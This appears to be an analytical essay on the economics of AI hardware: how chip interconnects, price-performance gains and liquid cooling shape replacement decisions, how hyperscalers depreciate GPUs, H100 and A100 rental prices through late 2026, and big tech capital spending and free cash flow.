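A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, each taking one byte, needs 2 terabytes of memory before storing any data about users' conversations. It would fit easily in one GB200 rack but would need at least four eight-chip H100 servers, which would have to exchange data over a slower network for every token. A Rubin chip can exchange 3.6 terabytes a second with others in its rack, but only 0.2 terabytes a second with chips in other racks, according to specifications in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* and chuanli11's *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). On Meta's network,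 Salpekar and colleagues found that delays were 7 times as long for messages between racks as for messages within a rack, and 30 times as long for messages between buildings.

A language model generates tokens in sequence, so these delays add up over a long answer. Buying more H100 servers lets a developer answer more users at once but doesn't make each answer much faster. The delays also slow down reinforcement learning, because the model must finish long attempts at a task before the software can reward them. *Musings on AI Companies* therefore treats large linked units as a new constraint on frontier training from 2025.

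Google's experience supports this. It trained Gemini 2.5 on TPU v5p chips, each about half as fast as an H100 but linked in far larger groups. Anthropic is a partial counterexample because it stayed at the frontier while using Amazon's Trainium2, which is linked in groups only slightly larger than the H100's, at its Project Rainier site in Indiana. Developers can also shrink a model by storing its parameters with less precision. At half a byte each, the invented model's parameters would fit on two H100 servers. Linking chips in small groups makes the largest models slower and more expensive to run, and how long a developer can tolerate that depends partly on its engineers' skill.

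Google and Amazon also release new chips yearly. Google followed the TPU v5p of late 2023 with the v6e in 2024 and the v7 in 2025, and Amazon released Trainium2 at the end of 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. A developer that avoids Nvidia still has to keep upgrading, but it may pay less each time. The TPU v6e is near the top for performance per dollar among the chips that Epoch AI has compared, while Nvidia's prices include a relatively high profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it deployed any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to switch. A small newcomer has less bargaining power.

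### How much better each generation is

Judging by Nvidia's own figures, a chip seems to become obsolete almost as soon as its successor ships. Nvidia (2026) advertises that Rubin delivers ten times the output of Blackwell for AI agents, and IT-Online's *Nvidia kicks off next-generation AI with Rubin* (2026) reports the company's promise of up to ten times lower cost per token. But before Rubin shipped, chuanli11 guessed that it would be only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra on most software not rewritten for it.

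Rubin's speed advantage over Blackwell depends largely on the arithmetic used. In 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, Nvidia rates Rubin at 5 times Blackwell's speed for inference and 3.5 times for training. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast. To get the larger gains, developers need to adapt their models to 4-bit numbers without losing too much quality. Rubin also reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell does, which is especially useful for inference.

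Over the long run, chips improve more slowly than advertised. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they become about 30% more cost-effective each year. It now estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The newer estimate counts bit-operations, which weight each calculation by the number of bits it handles, so speed gained by using less precise formats counts for less. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 did in 2016.

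At an improvement rate of 49% a year, capacity that cost an incumbent $10 billion would cost a newcomer $4.5 billion two years later, compared with $5.9 billion at the older rate. A tenfold fall in cost would take nearly six years at the newer rate and almost nine at the older one. A single chip generation might achieve that fall for a particular kind of work, but this would not justify writing down the value of every older chip.

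Energy efficiency improves at a similar pace. Rahman estimates in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that it doubles every two years. At that rate, it would be nearly four times as high after the four years between the H100 and Rubin. The table above implies a gain of only 2.4 times because it uses 16-bit speed and counts the whole site's power draw.

### Why new chips can need new buildings

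An H100 draws about 700 watts and a Blackwell chip up to 1,000, according to GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*. The GPUs in an eight-chip H100 server give off about 5.6 kilowatts of heat. Fans can remove that much, and an owner can spread the servers around a hall. A GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips close together so that short cables can link them, and the chips give off up to 72 kilowatts in the space of a large refrigerator.

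The Rubin rack produces too much heat for air cooling. It is entirely liquid-cooled, according to Hashrate Index, so a hall built for air-cooled servers needs new pipes, pumps and power feeds before it can hold one. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, new buildings took at least nine months to construct, and installing the hardware took another two or three.

The switch to liquid cooling reduced the value of incumbents' existing data centers. A company with many air-cooled halls had to rebuild them or keep them for older chips, while a newcomer could design for liquid cooling from the start. Newcomers will find it harder to gain the same advantage from Rubin, because it keeps the 72-chip liquid-cooled format and sites built for Blackwell can probably reuse much of their equipment.

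Nvidia and its manufacturing partner Foxconn plan to sell containers that hold seven Rubin racks with their cooling already fitted. Nvidia says the containers will cut installation from about six months to as little as 14 days on a prepared site. Filling a 100-megawatt site would take about 80 containers, and the owner would still have to secure the electricity supply.

### When it pays to replace an H100

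Whether an owner should replace a working chip depends on whether the site has power to spare. If it does, the old chip isn't keeping a new one out, and the rule is simple:

keep running while hourly rent > electricity + upkeep

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $0.9 billion a year to run, which comes to about 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour of capacity. An H100 that takes up 1.5 kilowatts therefore costs about 15 cents an hour to run. The chip's purchase price doesn't affect whether it is worth running, because the owner has already paid it.

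An H100 rented for $2.10 an hour in December 2025, according to Princeton CITP, which argues that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. That is hard to reconcile with a running cost of 15 cents an hour, or even with the 47 cents or so that an owner would need to cover the building and power equipment as well. If performance per dollar improved by 49% a year and rents fell at the matching rate, they would reach 15 cents in six and a half years. At 30% a year, they would take ten years.

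Fortune (2026) reports a much shorter economic life, using figures from an analyst named Brightman. In these figures, an H100 made $36,000 in its second year but was losing over $4,400 a year by its fourth. Electricity and upkeep, at 15 cents an hour, cost only about $1,350 a year, so a loss that large must include other costs, such as recovering the purchase price. A chip that never earns back its purchase price can still be worth running if its revenue exceeds its running costs.

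The rule changes when the site's power is fully used, because a new chip can go in only if an old one comes out. The owner should then compare what each earns per kilowatt:

replace if (new rent − running cost − purchase cost) ÷ new chip's power > (old rent − running cost) ÷ old chip's power

Rented at $2.10 an hour, the H100 earns $1.30 per kilowatt each hour after running costs. Suppose a Rubin chip costs $90,000, near the middle of the table's range. At Epoch AI's figure of 24 cents a year for each dollar of hardware, buying it costs $2.47 an hour. Running it costs another 26 cents. If it does the work of four H100s, as its 16-bit speed implies, and rents for four times as much, it earns $2.27 per kilowatt each hour after both costs, so the owner should replace the H100.

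The next table changes one input at a time. The 24 cents includes a return on the investment. If the hardware lasted only three years, the figure would rise to about 43 cents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that a one-gigawatt site would then cost $13 billion a year. At that rate, buying Rubin would cost $4.42 an hour.

| Inputs | Rubin earns, per kW each hour | H100 earns, per kW each hour | Better choice |
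|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2.27 | $1.30 | Replace |
| Rubin does the work of 12.5 H100s | $9.41 | $1.30 | Replace |
| Rubin does the work of 2.5 H100s | $1.01 | $1.30 | Keep |
| Rubin lasts three years (43 cents a year per dollar of hardware) | $1.49 | $1.30 | Replace |
| H100 rent falls to $1, and Rubin's to $4 | $0.51 | $0.56 | Keep |

Whether an H100 is still worth running when power is scarce depends most on how much useful work a new chip does. The figure of 12.5 H100s' worth of work per new chip assumes Nvidia's full fivefold gain over Blackwell, and at that level an H100 wastes power. Below about 2.8 H100s' worth, keeping the H100 is the better use of that power. Two owners with the same chips can therefore reach opposite decisions if only one has work that suits 4-bit arithmetic.

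Falling rents discourage replacement because both chips earn less, but only the new one still has a purchase price to recover. In this example, replacement is no longer worthwhile when an H100 rents for less than about $1.06 an hour. A glut of compute would therefore keep old chips running for longer. Goedecke makes a similar point about a collapse in AI investment, when providers short of cash could continue to serve models profitably from hardware they already own.

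Completely rebuilding an air-cooled hall for Rubin would add about 21 cents per kilowatt each hour, at Epoch AI's prices for buildings and power equipment, which isn't enough to change the starting case. The lost time is a bigger problem, because if the hall closed for nine months, the owner would need roughly another 15 months of higher earnings to make up for the lost H100 rent.

Owners who can choose should also fill empty space with new chips before replacing old ones. In the starting case, a Rubin chip in a new hall earns $2.27 per kilowatt each hour, while one that replaces H100s adds only $0.97. As long as Nvidia can't meet demand and new sites are opening, the oldest chips can stay in place even if the industry is short of power.

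On the figures above, H100s left behind by a failed owner would still be worth running. A new entrant could use them cheaply for experiments or to serve smaller models, but would still have to buy or rent newer hardware to get the linked memory that the largest models need. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* therefore goes too far when it argues that chips lose their usefulness too quickly for a crash to help new entrants, unlike the telephone networks that outlived the companies that built them.

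## What older chips are worth, in the market and in the accounts

An owner can ignore what an old chip cost when deciding whether to keep it running, but the owner's accountants must spread that cost over the chip's useful life, which is the number of years they expect the company to use it. This practice is called depreciation. If the accountants overestimate the useful life, the company reports profits that are too high, and investors may fund it on better terms than they would otherwise offer.

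### Spreading the cost of a purchase

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to be worth nothing at the end of their useful life. Under straight-line depreciation, it records an equal part of the $100 billion as an expense each year. The last column assumes the chips bring in $30 billion a year before depreciation.

| Useful life | Yearly expense | Value left in the accounts after three years | Reported profit in the first year |
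|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | Nothing | −$3.3 billion |
| 5 years | $20 billion | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $50 billion | $13.3 billion |

The company pays $100 billion in every row and eventually records all of it as an expense, so only the timing of the expense differs. If the company depreciates the chips over six years and they turn out to be useless after three, it has to write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

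The gap in annual depreciation expense widens when a company keeps buying chips. If it spends $100 billion at the start of each year, its expense in the third year is $100 billion with a three-year useful life, $60 billion with a five-year life and $50 billion with a six-year life.

The table below gives the useful lives for servers in the companies' annual filings for 2025.

| Company | Useful life | In use since |
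|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for a subset of its servers | January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | July 2022 |
| Oracle | 6 years | June 2024 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | January 2023 |

Most of these useful lives were once shorter. Alphabet and Microsoft each lengthened theirs from four years to six, and Oracle from five to six. Meta's change from five years to 5.5 reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

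In the same month, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. Tyagi points out in *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick* that Amazon and Meta had bought identical hardware. Both companies' estimates could still be right, because they cover ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and the two companies use their fleets for different work.

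### The case that these lives are too long

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks the companies overestimate how long their chips will last. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), he estimated in November 2025 that the largest of them would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argued that because Nvidia brings out new chips every two to three years, companies that buy them shouldn't be lengthening the useful lives they assume in their accounts.

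Burry's figure averages $59 billion a year. A company that depreciates chips over six years when three would be right understates its expense by a sixth of their cost each year, so an understatement of $59 billion would require about $350 billion of chips. The hyperscalers buy enough hardware for that to be plausible. His inference from Nvidia's release schedule to a chip's useful life is weaker, since an old chip can be worth running long after its successor ships.

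The writer Rihard Jarc argued for an even shorter life of one to two years, and *The Economist* warned that lives that short could take $2 trillion to $4 trillion off the market value of the big technology companies. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* (2025) cites both and disagrees with them.

Nvidia answered its critics by saying that old chips find new buyers. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton CITP's technology policy clinic, replied that this would justify a useful life of five or six years only if those buyers could absorb the supply at decent prices. He argued that Nvidia's data-centre revenue, more than $115 billion a year, was many times what the usual buyers of old chips could spend. Buyers would also need power, cooling and expertise, and the firms that have these are largely the ones that would be selling.

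New generations make the problem worse, in his view, because each wave of discarded chips needs buyers before the next one arrives. He compares this to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value a year.

### Moving old chips to easier work

A hyperscaler may never need to sell its older chips. MBI Deep Dives describes how it can move them to other jobs instead. A new Blackwell chip takes over the largest training runs, and the H100 it displaces goes to inference, smaller training runs or adapting finished models. That H100 in turn displaces an A100, which goes to routine inference or to non-AI work that still benefits from a GPU. MBI Deep Dives had earlier criticised the longer useful lives but changed its mind after readers objected.

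The argument is stronger for companies that have other uses for their chips. Google or Microsoft can move a chip to video processing, scientific simulation or internal analytics. A company that only serves AI models has fewer alternatives, as MBI Deep Dives acknowledges. CoreWeave nevertheless uses the same six-year depreciation period as Microsoft.

Azure's long use of its V100s had precedents. In 2023 it retired machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips, seven to nine years after those chips launched. In November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that A100s shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. Blockworks' *Friday charts* interprets her remark as a reply to Burry. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making that claim, and a fully used chip may still earn very little.

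*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by Ornn, a company that sells data on compute prices, provides more useful evidence. It compares the cost of generating a million tokens on different rented chips. One test used gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model that anyone can download and that uses only 5.1 billion parameters for each token. At full use, a million output tokens cost 12 cents on an A100, 27 cents on an H100 and 15 cents on a B200, a Blackwell chip.

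The A100 does well here because its rent is low and the model needs little calculation per token. If nothing else changed, its rent could more than double before the H100 became the cheaper choice for this model. The A100 loses this advantage with Llama-2-70B, an older model that uses all its parameters for every token. Ornn estimates a cost of 28 cents on the A100, 26 cents on the H100 and 16 cents on the B200.

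The gpt-oss results for the A100 and H100 also come from tests with different software setups, which may explain part of the gap. Still, they show that a six-year-old chip can compete on price for customers who can wait, such as those who run batch evaluations or long-running agents.

### Rental prices up to December 2026

Rental prices are a test of both arguments because they show what people will pay to use an old chip. They fell steeply at first. The H100 once rented for over $8 an hour. By December 17, 2025, its price had fallen to $2.10 and the A100's to $1.35, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data that Princeton CITP cites.

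Kshirsagar saw this as proof that the second-hand market was failing. If old chips moved in an orderly way to lower-value uses, he argued, the A100 would have rented for much less than the H100, since it cost about a third as much to buy. But it rented for 64% as much while doing only about 30% as much calculation. The narrow gap in rental prices suggests that the older chip was holding its price unusually well.

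He also predicted that running H100s where power is scarce would become untenable once Blackwell chips were plentiful. Blackwell chips did arrive in large numbers, but H100 rents rose, though many analysts had expected them to fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of a one-year H100 contract climbed from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

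Demand grew partly because people began using AI agents for long tasks and because image and video generation grew rapidly. Newly funded developers were also looking for chips. Meanwhile, memory became scarce. Contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result, which limited supply as demand rose.

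SemiAnalysis reported that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Large AI developers made the shortage worse for everyone else by renewing their H100 contracts instead of returning the chips. SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data to investors, so it isn't a neutral observer, but its account fits the other price records.

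Those records measure different things. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contracts of a fixed length. Other trackers collect advertised prices, which providers often leave unchanged for months even as the share of their chips being rented changes. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a large difference between an index of actual neocloud rentals and the median of 36 advertised rates.

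| Date | What the figure measures | Rent per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 |
| December 17, 2025 | Silicon Data's index (Princeton CITP) | $2.10 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Neocloud transactions (EconoTimes) | $2.74 |
| October 12–18, 2026 | Advertised rates (EconoTimes) | $3.53 |

Only the two SemiAnalysis figures form a consistent series. Much of the apparent doubling in rents between the October 2025 contract price and the October 2026 advertised rate comes from the difference in method. The daily prices that S&P Global Energy launched in late 2026 will give another consistent series, but they cover only on-demand and interruptible rentals, and most of the market by value is in longer contracts.

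Ornn's index of short-term A100 rents also rose, by 20% between March and September 2026. Over the same period, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them.

How much rents rose over the year is less clear, because news reports give different versions of an analysis of Ornn's data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October 2026. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the rise since January 1 at 143% for the H200, 111% for the B200, 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the rise at 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. According to Asianet, the range from 9% to 143% instead measures how far rents stood above the level they would have reached by falling in a straight line over a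 six-year life.

Asianet Newsable's version is probably right, because it separates two measures that iXBT seems to have merged. It also fits the H100 figures above better, since a 35% rise from $2.10 gives $2.84, close to October's $2.74, while a 54% rise gives $3.23. One remaining difficulty is that a rent that had risen 160% since January should be more than 160% above a line that had fallen since January, unless Andreessen Horowitz started the line from an earlier price. In both versions, every chip covered, including the A100, cost more to rent in October than in January.

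The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Its lead over the H100 evidently came from renters paying for room to hold large models, and memory capacity is also where the oldest chips are weakest.

Some sellers made claims that went beyond the data. Chase Lochmiller, who runs the data-centre company Crusoe, said in October that both A100s and H100s rented for more than when they were new, according to Ko's *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*. That is hard to reconcile with the H100's peak rental price of over $8 an hour. It may be more accurate for long contracts, since SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100s at rates agreed two or three years earlier.

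According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, SemiAnalysis reported that rental contract prices for the B300 and GB300, which are among the newest chips, fell 10% in November, and that many contracts had never shown a monthly fall before. Elon Musk replied that rents were falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs but rising sharply for large, well-networked groups. SpaceX rents out such groups, so Musk has a stake in that view. SpaceX reportedly cut its Blackwell rents for smaller customers from at least $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

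SpaceX also discounted older chips. Anthropic reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for around $5 an hour, below Ornn's latest transaction price of $6.53, according to Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

Politics may explain part of the fall. On November 16 the US government stopped Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia chips abroad. An unusual number of used B300 systems then came up for sale as operators in Southeast Asia tried to reduce their exposure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026). Inside China, smuggled B300 servers were selling for about $3 million, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States.

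World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* relays reports from early December that some AI companies were reselling computing capacity they regretted renting, and that prices for multi-year leases had dropped sharply. The main rental indices were still fairly steady, so this was not yet a general collapse. However, the indices draw mostly on neoclouds and could miss a change at the hyperscalers, which own most of the chips.

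### When supply catches up

The 2026 shortage showed that four- and six-year-old chips still work and that many customers can use them, but not how much those customers would pay for them if new chips were easy to get.

An H100 bought for $40,000 at the start of 2024 is worth $20,000 in the accounts at the end of 2026 if it is depreciated over six years, and $16,000 if over five. Power, upkeep and its share of the building cost about 47 cents an hour. At October's rent of $2.74 an hour, a year of constant use would bring in about $19,900 after those costs. That is almost all of the $20,000 remaining under the six-year schedule, which suggests that a six-year life is cautious.

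If anyone could buy Rubin chips without waiting, competition would push H100 rents towards the cost of doing the same work on a Rubin chip. On the costs used in the previous section, a Rubin chip must earn about $3.26 an hour to cover its purchase, running costs and building. It does the work of four H100s, so H100 rents would move towards about 81 cents an hour. The same H100 would then earn only about $3,000 a year, or $9,000 over the rest of its six-year life. That would be enough to justify keeping it running, but not valuing it at $20,000.

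Rents might settle somewhat above 81 cents, because that figure assumes that the Rubin chips never stand idle and that customers can use them as easily as a small group of H100s. Even so, the example shows how Burry's critics can be right about how long chips last while the accounts still overstate the chips' value.

Longer contracts give some idea of what the market expects. Ornn publishes estimated rents for different contract lengths, and comparing a five-year contract with a three-year one gives the implied rent for the last two years:

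rent in years 4 and 5 = (60 × five-year monthly price − 36 × three-year monthly price) ÷ 24

In August 2026, the price of renting an H100 for three years was 68.2% of the one-month price, and the five-year price was 59.8%. Together, these imply a rent for the last two years of the five-year term of 47% of the one-month price. At a one-month price of $2.74 an hour, that would be $1.29 an hour for a chip between seven and nine years past its announcement. The same calculation gives 74% for the A100, 33% for the H200 and 31% for the B200.

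Rents for the H200 and B200 rose the most in 2026, and Ornn's analysts expect them to fall the most steeply, which is consistent with the shortage having caused much of the increase. The analysts' figures are estimates, not binding offers.

Signed contracts show the same pattern. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that cloud companies earned about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, more than $20 million on three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years, so the lowest-priced five-year contracts leave little or nothing for running costs and profit if the hardware is worthless at the end.

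The comparison overstates the expected fall, because customers get a discount for committing and some of the contracts predate the shortage. Microsoft signed the cheapest contract, with the data-centre company IREN, in November 2025.

A long contract also determines who loses if rents drop. An owner with a five-year take-or-pay contract can recover its costs as long as the customer stays solvent. AI developers sign most of the largest such contracts, so they carry much of the risk that seems to be missing from their suppliers' accounts. A developer that had locked in 2026 prices would keep paying them after rents fell, while a newcomer could rent the same chips for less.

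Flat spending on AI could also end the chip shortage. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. A company that pays more for chips and earns less per token has to produce many more tokens from each chip. World Journal cites evidence that total spending on AI had levelled off because use was not growing fast enough to make up for cheaper tokens. If that continues, rents will have to fall even if no new chips arrive.

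### Separating the questions about a fleet

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered criticism of useful lives in November 2026 by saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, argues that this settles less than it seems to, because the dispute mixes up three questions: whether depreciation is too slow, whether a company needs to spend more than its depreciation just to keep its position, and whether the whole investment will earn less than it costs to fund.

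Rajgopal reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could find out, and published the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta was the easiest case because it had disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and, by his account, did not rent computing power to outsiders. But Meta uses many of its chips to choose which advertisements people see, so there is no rental income to show what those chips earn.

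Rajgopal distinguishes four ways to value a chip:

- Historical cost is the price the company paid, less depreciation so far.
- Value in use is what the chip will earn inside the business.
- Exit value is what a buyer would pay for it.
- Replacement value is what the same amount of useful work would cost to buy now.

These values can differ widely. The H100 in the earlier example has a depreciated historical cost of $20,000 after three years of a six-year life. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, its replacement value is about $12,000. During a shortage, its value in use could be higher than either. People who disagree about whether $20,000 is right are often comparing it with different measures of value.

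Maintenance spending, in Warren Buffett's 1986 sense, is what a company must spend to stay where it is, including keeping its competitive position. Investors often use depreciation as a rough guide to it. Depreciating a $100 billion fleet of chips over six years comes to $16.7 billion a year. At the same 49% rate of improvement, replacing the fleet's computing capacity after six years would cost only about $9 billion in total. But if a rival doubled an equal fleet within a year, matching it would cost about $67 billion. By Buffett's definition, the $67 billion is closer to what a frontier developer faces.

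The third question is whether the investment pays. Suppose the $100 billion of chips brings in $22 billion a year before depreciation, lasts exactly six years and is then worth nothing. Accurate accounts would show a profit of $5.3 billion every year. But to investors who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the six payments of $22 billion are worth only $95.8 billion on the day of purchase, so the company has lost them $4.2 billion.

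American accounting rules wouldn't require a write-down in that case. The test adds up the cash a company expects from its equipment without discounting later years, and six payments of $22 billion come to $132 billion. Outsiders can rarely do the calculation, because companies don't disclose what their chips earn. Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a table of its fleet that investors can audit.

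## How much the largest companies are spending, and where the money comes from

Total quarterly capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle has more than doubled in a year, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). These five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI chips, so their budgets largely determine how much compute frontier developers can use or rent.

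In May 2026, Epoch AI said hyperscalers' capital expenditure was growing at a fairly steady 70% a year. Spending in the latest quarter was 118% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

The table below gives figures for four of the companies. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's figures cover the twelve months to September 2026, and the others cover July to September.

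| Company | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Free cash flow a year earlier | Planned capital expenditure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (12 months) | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | $14.8 billion | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $24.6 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | About $26 billion | About $170 billion |
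| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $10.6 billion | $135–145 billion |

Amazon's cash figures come from Amazon (2026), and Alphabet's from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Microsoft's come from Martin's *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026), and Meta's mainly from TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026). Subtracting the three quarterly figures from $230.4 billion leaves roughly $99 billion for Amazon and Oracle together, although the companies define spending slightly differently.

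Amazon plans to spend 72% more in 2026 than the $128 billion it spent in 2025. The top of Alphabet's planned range is more than twice what it spent in 2025. The four companies' plans total between $720 billion and $740 billion. With Oracle included, the five companies spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Barron's analysis that Mint (2026) published in August. Analysts expected them to spend another $469 billion in the second half, which would bring the year's total to about $800 billion.

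### What the totals include besides frontier AI

Much of this $800 billion a year pays for other things, so a frontier developer doesn't need to spend that much. Amazon, for example, has retail warehouses to equip, and D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company's $220 billion also includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says most of that sum is for AI data centres.

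The AI data centres serve many customers. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside companies and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. Meta needs chips for the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that these systems used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 and that frontier AI used the other half.

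Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than frontier model companies. OpenAI still accounted for about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the following quarter, according to Martin.

Capital expenditure also leaves out some compute that the companies use. Meta rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and most of that rent is a running cost. The chips appear in the suppliers' capital expenditure instead, so adding Meta's rental bills to the five companies' total would count some hardware twice.

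### How accounting and prices move the figures

In July, Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing what it planned to build. The company had decided to spread the cost of its data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, which changed how it classifies the buildings it leases.

American accounting rules distinguish finance leases from operating leases. A finance lease resembles buying the building with a loan, and Microsoft counts the building's value as capital expenditure when the lease begins. An operating lease is treated as rent, which Microsoft leaves out of capital expenditure. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers most of the building's remaining life, which accountants commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a new building covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life. Assuming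 a longer life can therefore turn a finance lease into an operating lease without changing the rent.

The change makes comparisons with earlier quarters harder. Microsoft's capital expenditure rose 30% in the September quarter, from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion. If the $15 billion reduction was split evenly between the last two quarters of 2026, Microsoft would have reported about $52.7 billion under the old rule, an increase of 51%.

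Removing building leases from capital expenditure also affects the apparent shift towards chips. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the September quarter, up from about 66% in the previous three quarters and about 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). They came to about $34 billion, which would have been 64% of the total if leases were still counted, so the latest rise in the share may come entirely from the change in the rule. The rise over the whole year is real, since spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled from about $17 billion.

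Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast again in October, to about $170 billion, this time because data-centre capacity it had arranged to rent from other companies arrived late, which pushed the spending into later months. Neither reduction was a decision to build less. Martin reports that Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027.

Higher prices distort the totals in the other direction. As a hypothetical example, suppose memory makes up 10% of a server's cost and the price of memory quadruples. The same server would then cost 30% more, so a company that raised its budget by 30% would get only as many servers as before.

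The hyperscalers have felt this effect. Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets included higher memory and storage costs (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*), but the company didn't say in October how much of the increase came from those costs. Microsoft also brought another gigawatt of capacity into use between April and June, and it expects to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

Epoch AI put the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 systems at $38 billion, while Digital Citizen gave $47 billion for one with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. If the five companies had spent all $230.4 billion on such sites, they could have bought roughly 6.1 gigawatts at the lower price or 4.9 at the higher one. Rubin sites would do more work per gigawatt, so the 4.9 gigawatts could still provide more compute.

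Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that component prices were affecting everyone in much the same way. That is probably true of companies buying servers today, but incumbents also have servers they bought before memory became expensive. Latecomers usually benefit from cheaper computation, but the memory shortage took away part of that benefit in 2026. To that extent, the shortage was a barrier even in Stigler's narrow sense, because newcomers had to pay a cost that incumbents had partly avoided.

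### Which companies can pay from their own cash

In the latest quarter, the five companies spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated in cash, according to PYMNTS Intelligence. Only Microsoft covered its spending with operating cash.

Amazon's shortfall is the largest in the table. In the twelve months to September, its operations generated $168.3 billion, 29% more than in the previous twelve months. Its net purchases of property and equipment rose 82%, from $115.9 billion to $210.7 billion, so it spent about $1.25 on them for every dollar its operations generated.

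Alphabet spent $1.22 for every dollar of operating cash in the September quarter, but two unusual items made the ratio worse. It paid a $5.2 billion European fine from 2018, and it built up stocks of TPU chips to sell to other companies. Chips held for sale count as inventory, so they reduce operating cash flow without adding to capital expenditure. Without the fine, Alphabet's spending would have exceeded its operating cash by $3.9 billion instead of $9.1 billion. It also had $265.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover shortfalls of that size for years.

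Meta spent $1.06 for every dollar of operating cash. This small shortfall was its first in more than ten years, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). Meta also recorded a $9.9 billion legal charge in the quarter, which will use up more cash if the company has not yet paid it.

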